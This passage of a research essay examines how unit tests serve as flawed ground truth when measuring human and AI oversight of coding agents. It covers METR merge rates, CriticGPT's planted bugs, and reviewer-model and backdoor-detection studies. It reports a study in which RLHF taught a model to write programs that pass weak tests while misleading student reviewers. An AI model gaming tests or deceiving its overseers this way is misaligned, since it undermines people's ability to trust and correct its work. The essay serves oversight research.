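Anthropic's figures about its own code measure acceptance even less directly. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in September 2025 that "70, 80, 90 percent of the code is written by Claude". Anthropic has since said that Claude writes over 80% of its merged code. These figures don't count the patches people threw away. If an agent wrote 100 patches of which 40 were merged, and people wrote 10 that were all merged, the agent would have written 80% of the merged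 patches with an acceptance rate of 40%.

Anthropic also reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues partly disagree, estimated what this means for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI speeds up nothing else, a standard economic model gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8 times. But that treats each new line as worth as much as an old one. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, so the wordiness that maintainers object to in patches also inflates output measured in lines. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4, which gives a gain of about 1.8 to 2.1 times in Kwa's more detailed model. Kwa still thinks 2.5 times is a reasonable central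 estimate.

### Which uses of a test score survive

Test scores can still rank models that are far apart, as on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. In METR's horizon estimates too, Claude 4.5 Sonnet comes first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet last or joint last, whether the code is judged by tests or by maintainers. But GPT-5 falls from second place when maintainers judge the code, which shows that test scores are unreliable for ranking the models in between, especially models from different companies, which may have trained them for different qualities.

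A developer of agents can also use tests to detect regressions, where a new version does worse than the old one. Both versions attempt the same tasks, so faults in the tests affect both and largely cancel out. If two versions get different results on 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √50 / 500, or 1.4 percentage points, so a drop of three points is unlikely to be chance. But an unchanged score doesn't rule out a regression. A version that started to duplicate existing functions would still pass, and one that had memorized the fixes might pass even if it had become worse at new problems.

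A score of 60% doesn't show that an agent can resolve 60% of real issues. On METR's averages, maintainers would merge about 24% of such an agent's first attempts, or 35% after adjusting for how strictly they judge human patches. These figures may not hold elsewhere, because the ratio of merge rate to test score varied between models and projects, and the issues were small ones that came with tests. If a developer chose the tasks and corrected the patches, the share of issues eventually resolved could be well above 60%, but test scores don't measure how much of the developer's time that would take.

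## Oversight experiments in which tests play the expert

Sandwiching experiments need experts to check how well non-expert overseers supervised a model, but experiments on code often use tests instead. The overseer gets a point for approving a patch that passes the tests or rejecting one that fails them, so every mistake in the tests distorts the overseer's score. If these mistakes are random, an improvement in oversight looks smaller than it is. A careless overseer who tends to make the same mistakes as the tests can also outscore a good one.

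### A human study with unit tests as the truth

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. RLHF rewards a model for answers that people approve of or are predicted to approve of. One of the two tasks was programming, with problems from APPS, a benchmark of algorithm problems that have an average of 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

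Ten students with Python experience judged programs that the model had written before and after the training. They had 10 minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and didn't know which version had written it. In a pilot, the students had relied on two or three simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model during training for passing each problem's two simplest tests.

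The students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs after the training, although the share that passed all the tests barely rose. They misjudged 45.7% of the programs, up from 31.3%. On problems that the model failed both before and after the training, they approved 47.9% of the later programs and 29.6% of the earlier ones. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the extra errors weren't due to less effort.

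Unit tests suit this study fairly well. An algorithm problem specifies what the program should output, nobody will have to maintain the program, and the question was whether people could tell if it worked. The labels can still be wrong. A student who finds a bug that all 34 tests miss loses the point. The study counts false positives only among programs that fail the tests, so a student who approves a working program that fails an unfair test adds to the false positive rate. But some programs failed by a wide margin. In one example, the later program passed 26.8% of the problem's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one, yet it passed every test the student wrote.

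The labels also don't account for readability. After the training, the incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which led the students to rely on their own tests instead of reading the code. A maintainer would have counted the poor readability against the programs.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code and argued, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that the training setup was unrealistic. The model could read only 384 tokens (word fragments) of each programming problem, which cut off 30 to 35% of them. Its answers had the same limit, which may have pushed it towards dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues retrained a model only for the study's other task, answering questions about a story. With a newer model and the full story available, training raised accuracy from 49% to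 72%, whereas in the original setup the reward had risen without a gain in accuracy.

The critics didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human study. The students approved many failing programs, and the critics don't dispute the use of unit tests to identify them. But the critique makes the study weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such programs.

### Planted bugs and human ratings

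*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, used a different ground truth, bugs planted in the code by contractors. The researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT, and compared its reviews with those of paid programmers working with or without its help. The contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to add subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. A review scored well if it pointed out the planted bug.

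In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that returns a list of n empty lists:

`return [[] for _ in range(n)]`

The edited version was:

`return [[]] * n`

The output looks the same, but it contains the same list n times, so anything added to one entry appears in all of them. Both versions would pass a test that compares the output for n = 3 with three empty lists. The experimenters know the second version is wrong, even without a better test, because the contractor recorded the bug.

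McAleese and colleagues wanted a method for open-ended tasks with no automatic check. Without a known bug to check for, raters may prefer a review for its style or fail to verify an obscure claim in it. The raters agreed more often about whether a review had caught a known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks.

Planted bugs are a good measure of how much an overseer catches but not of how often it raises false alarms, because a review that reports some other fault may have found a real one. McAleese and colleagues relied on human ratings to measure false alarms, and the raters judged that models raised many more nitpicks and invented problems than people did. The planted bugs were also more severe and harder to find than the natural bugs in a second test set, which people had already noticed in ChatGPT's answers. On that second set, raters preferred CriticGPT's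 reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

Human ratings are also imperfect, because they can depend on the help the rater gets. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers that one rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem and a second rater saw the report, the second rating was substantially lower in 24% of cases. Without such reports, second raters marked down only 6% of the answers that had been called flawless. Some difference is expected, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT found something to criticize. But if an overseer's assistant can also influence the person whose ratings serve as the ground truth, the assistant will look better than it is.

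The same project also ran an experiment that used test results as the ground truth. The researchers sampled many solutions to hard programming-contest problems and paired one that passed the test suite with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution and couldn't run the code. Reviews from an early critic model didn't help them significantly. The experiments with planted bugs used different code, a different critic and a different task, so the difference in results may not be due to the choice of ground truth. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic didn't help because finding each solution had taken far more computing than writing one review.

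Sampling many solutions also makes the tests' mistakes matter more. Suppose 1% of a model's solutions to a hard problem are correct, and the tests wrongly pass 1% of the incorrect ones. Of 10,000 solutions, 100 would be correct and 99 would be incorrect but pass, so about half of the solutions that the experiment treated as correct would be wrong. McAleese and colleagues don't report how often their tests passed incorrect solutions.

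### What the 2026 studies used as truth

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, studied when a weak language model can judge a stronger coding agent's work. They collected 411 records of agents' attempts at real issues and used each project's official tests to decide which patches were correct. Six reviewer models could accept a patch, reject it or answer that they were uncertain.

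In one case, Django's `isnull` option was supposed to reject any value other than true or false. The agent's patch checked whether the value was in the pair `(True, False)`. Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the patch accepted 1 and failed the official test. The issue was about exactly this kind of value, so the label looks fair.

Reviewers who saw only the patch accepted almost everything. When Guo and colleagues also showed them the results of the official tests, two of the six reviewers matched the label on all 122 attempts in the held-out set. But the labels come from those same results, so a perfect score shows only that the reviewers could read and act on them. Guo and colleagues call this condition an upper bound on what weak reviewers could do with reliable checks, since nobody has the official tests when reviewing new work.

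They also tried a version that could work in practice, with automatic error checks and generated tests. It caught 76% of the failing patches by GPT-5.4 but also rejected 66% of the passing ones, which makes it a poor reviewer by the tests' standard. Weak tests alone can't explain this result. Even if 20% of the passing patches were actually broken and it had rejected all of those, it would still have rejected about 57% of the working ones.

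Judging the reviewer by maintainers' decisions instead of tests could completely change how well it appears to perform. METR's maintainers refused about 60% of the patches that passed tests, so a reviewer that always agreed with them would be scored as wrongly rejecting about 60% of good patches if "good" meant passing tests. Guo and colleagues give no reason to think that their reviewer rejected the patches maintainers would have refused, but test labels couldn't show it if it had.

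Nearly half of the 411 attempts come from two sets in which the agent either submitted a correct patch or changed nothing. A reviewer that approved any patch containing code would match every label in these sets. Guo and colleagues report them separately because these sets can't show whether a reviewer catches defective patches. They also built 34 cases by deleting one necessary piece from an official fix, so they have planted faults as well as test labels.

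Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, used planted faults as the truth. A small model inspected a Python codebase containing 11 planted backdoors, pieces of code that would let an attacker in. It found six (54.5%) when the code followed no special rules and ten (90.9%) when the code followed strict conventions and the model had a tool for looking up documentation, a difference of only four backdoors. As with CriticGPT, the share of planted faults found doesn't measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

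| Study | Overseers | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Students with 10 minutes per program | All of a problem's unit tests |
| McAleese and colleagues | Paid programmers, AI critics, or both together | Planted bugs, bugs people had already found, and human ratings |
| Guo and colleagues | Six language models | Official tests, plus some planted omissions |
| Winninger | One small language model | 11 planted backdoors |
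| Shen and colleagues | Three Claude 5.5 models | Strengthened tests, with labels corrected afterward |

### How random errors shrink a real gain

Let a be the overseer's true accuracy, meaning the share of patches they judge correctly, and let e be the share of patches with a wrong label. Suppose that the labels err independently of the overseer, so that the overseer is as accurate on mislabelled patches as on the rest. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the overseer matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

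measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

The measured gain in accuracy is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2e. If e is 0.25, the measured gain is half the true gain, so an overseer who improves from 60% to 80% appears to improve from 55% to 65%. Distinguishing the smaller gain from chance takes roughly four times as many patches.

An error rate of 0.25 is realistic when tests stand in for a maintainer. By METR's averages, about 58% of patches passed the tests and about 33% were acceptable after adjustment. If all the acceptable patches passed, the tests mislabeled about 25% of the patches. Errors are less common if the experiment measures only whether the code works. At an error rate of 0.1, the measured gain is 80% of the true gain.

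Independent errors don't change the ranking of the overseers as long as e is below 0.5. An experimenter who knows e can also recover the true accuracy, a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). For example, a measured accuracy of 65% with e at 0.25 implies a true accuracy of 80%.

Shen and colleagues made a similar calculation for Claude Opus 5.5, whose acceptance rate for wrong patches was 22 points lower at high effort than at low. If a random fifth of those patches were actually correct, the true improvement would be 27 points. They add that this covers only random errors, and that consistently overstrict tests could have a different effect.

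### When the overseer and the tests make the same mistakes

The errors of tests and hurried overseers are probably not independent, because both tend to miss the same things. Both may check the example in the issue but not whether the patch duplicates existing code.

Suppose 100 patches pass the tests, and experts would accept 50 of them. The tests label all 100 as good. One overseer approves everything, while another makes exactly the decisions that the experts would make:

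| Overseer | Score against tests | Score against experts |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 50% |
| Decides as the experts would | 50% | 100% |

An experimenter who relied on the tests would prefer the overseer who does nothing. Collecting more patches wouldn't help, because a larger sample would make the experimenter more confident in the same wrong answer.

A small change to the formula covers this case. Let c be the overseer's accuracy on the mislabelled patches alone. The overseer loses a deserved point on each mislabelled patch they judge correctly, and gains an undeserved one on each they misjudge:

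measured accuracy = a + e(1 − 2c)

When c equals a, this is the same as the earlier formula. If one overseer's true accuracy is higher by Δa and its accuracy on the mislabelled patches is higher by Δc, its score is higher by Δa − 2eΔc. The more accurate overseer therefore scores lower whenever 2eΔc exceeds Δa. In the example, Δa is 0.5, e is 0.5 and Δc is 1, so the perfect overseer scores 50 points lower.

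The reversal can happen even when some patches fail the tests. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong because the tests pass code that no maintainer would want. An overseer learns to recognise such code, and their accuracy on those patches improves from 10% to 90%, with no change on the others. Their true accuracy rises by 20 points overall, but their score against the tests falls by 20. A researcher who tuned an oversight method to raise that score would remove the overseer's ability to recognise unwanted code.

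Wen and colleagues' results show that overseers can resemble weak tests. The students' verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two simplest tests (0.59) than with whether it passed all of them (0.49). If the researchers had measured correctness with only the two simplest tests, the students would probably have looked like better judges than they were.

### Rejections that named a real defect

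The AI reviewers in Shen and colleagues' experiment may have lost points for being right. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, they reviewed the 35 patches labelled correct 315 times and rejected them 27 times. Language models then classified the main claim in each rejection:

| Main claim of the rejection | Number |
|---|---|
| A real defect that the official fix shares | 18 |
| A real defect outside what the issue asks for | 5 |
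| A real defect within what the issue asks for | 1 |
| A defect that doesn't occur | 1 |
| A claim the models couldn't verify | 2 |

Only one of the 27 rejections clearly rested on a false claim. The labels are mostly based on whether a patch behaves like the official fix, so a reviewer who rejects a patch for a real fault that the official fix shares is marked wrong.

Whether to penalise the reviewer for the rejection depends on the experiment's aim. The rejection is a mistake if the aim is to recognise patches as good as the one the project merged, but it may be right if the aim is to find defects that matter, and the official fix may be flawed too. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the official fixes they saw, so a maintainer might not accept a patch even if it resembles the official fix.

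The classification is uncertain because no person checked it, although the researchers hid which rejections the labels counted as mistakes by mixing in 27 rejections of patches labelled wrong. Two models classified each claim separately and agreed poorly on whether a complaint went beyond the purpose of the change. The 18 rejections may also involve only a few patches, since each patch had nine reviews.

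These label problems hardly affect the study's main conclusion. The reviewers rejected about 9% of the patches labelled correct, and not counting the 18 rejections as errors would lower that to 3%. Their larger error was accepting about half or more of the patches labelled wrong. In an experiment on overseers who object more often, the same label problems could largely determine the result.

Rechecking labels only where the overseer disagrees with them inflates the overseer's score. When the overseer and the label are both wrong, they agree, so nobody rechecks the patch and the overseer is marked correct. If the overseer's true accuracy is a, the share of wrong labels is e, and the errors are independent, the score after such a recheck is a + (1 − a)e. With 10% of the labels wrong, an overseer who tosses a coin would score 55% instead of 50%. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels to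 avoid this bias.

### Having experts review random samples

Experts can correct the labels by reviewing only a sample of the patches. The experimenter can divide the patches by test result, draw at random from each group and ask experts to judge the selected patches without seeing the test result or the overseer's decision.

Suppose 60% of a large batch passes the tests. Experts review 60 of the passing patches and accept 30, then review 40 of the failing ones and accept 2. Weighting each acceptance rate by its group's share of the batch gives:

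0.6 × 30/60 + 0.4 × 2/40 = 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32

About 32% of the batch is acceptable, although 60% passes the tests. The standard error is about 4.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 24% to 40%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the passing patches, where the experts' decisions split evenly. Using the same 100 reviews on 78 passing and 22 failing patches would lower the standard error only slightly, to 3.9 points.

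The same 100 reviews can be used to score overseers. Suppose overseer A rejects all 40 failing patches in the sample and approves 55 of the passing ones, including all 30 that the experts accept. Overseer B approves 36 passing patches, of which the experts accept 27, and 4 failing patches, of which the experts accept one.

| Overseer | Agrees with tests | Agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 73% |
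| B | 72% | 84% |

B is the better overseer when judged against the experts, though A scores far higher against the tests. Each score against the experts has a standard error of about four points, so an experimenter would want more reviews before relying on the size of B's lead.

Both samples have to be random. If the experimenter sent the experts only suspicious-looking patches, the acceptance rates would not describe the two groups. The overseers also mustn't see the experts' decisions before finishing their own work, because sandwiching is meant to show what overseers can do without expert help.

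Maintainers also need to review a large enough sample of failing patches. METR's maintainers reviewed so few that the true acceptance rate for these patches could be anywhere from nearly zero to 19%. If 40% of a batch fails the tests, that range makes the share of acceptable patches in the whole batch uncertain by almost eight percentage points.

Expert decisions are also noisy. Dividing by METR's golden baseline of 68% to correct for this would raise the estimate from 32% to 47%, but an experimenter could instead measure a baseline for these experts by mixing golden patches into the sample.

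### When tests are enough, and when cheap labels are worth a bias

Tests alone are enough to score the overseer if the experiment is only about whether code behaves correctly and the tests are strong. Strong tests cover unusual inputs as well as the example in the issue, and accept any behaviour that the task allows. Algorithm problems with exact answers come closest to having such tests. Django's `isnull` patch is also a good case, because the issue rules out the behaviour that the test catches. The overseer must not see the test results, or the experiment measures only whether the overseer can repeat them.

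Tests aren't enough if the experiment is meant to measure whether overseers can tell if a project should merge a patch, or if the issue doesn't specify the right behaviour. They are also a poor choice for comparing a method that makes overseers attend to design with one that makes them run more tests, because running more tests brings overseers' judgments closer to the labels whether or not it brings them closer to an expert's. In these cases, a score of 95% against tests would show that overseers can predict test results, which is a different skill from recognising work that an expert would accept.

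There is still a good argument for using tests as labels despite their known bias. Tests give nearly the same result on every run, cost little and let different research groups score overseers on the same patches. Human judgments are less stable. McAleese and colleagues found that raters often disagreed about which of two code reviews was better, especially without a known bug as a reference.

A larger sample can also more than make up for random errors in the tests. Suppose one overseer's true accuracy is 75% and another's is 80%. If experts judge 100 patches for each, the five-point difference has a standard error of about six points, so the experiment would probably miss it. Tests with a random error rate of 10% would shrink the difference to four points. But with 5,000 patches for each overseer, the standard error would be only 0.9 points, so the experiment would almost certainly detect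 the difference.

This advantage is greatest when the overseer is a model. Reviews in Shen and colleagues' experiment cost 12 cents or less on average, so paying experts to label thousands of patches would cost far more than the reviews. With human overseers, judging 5,000 programs at 10 minutes each would take one person more than 800 hours, so a study will usually be small enough for experts to check a substantial part of it.

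The argument also requires the bias to be known and to affect every overseer equally. The bias can change with a new agent, and an overseer with a new tool may start or stop making the same mistakes as the tests. Researchers can reasonably use tests for the many comparisons they make while developing an oversight method, but they need expert reviews of a fresh random sample before claiming that the method works, and again when the agent or the overseer changes substantially.
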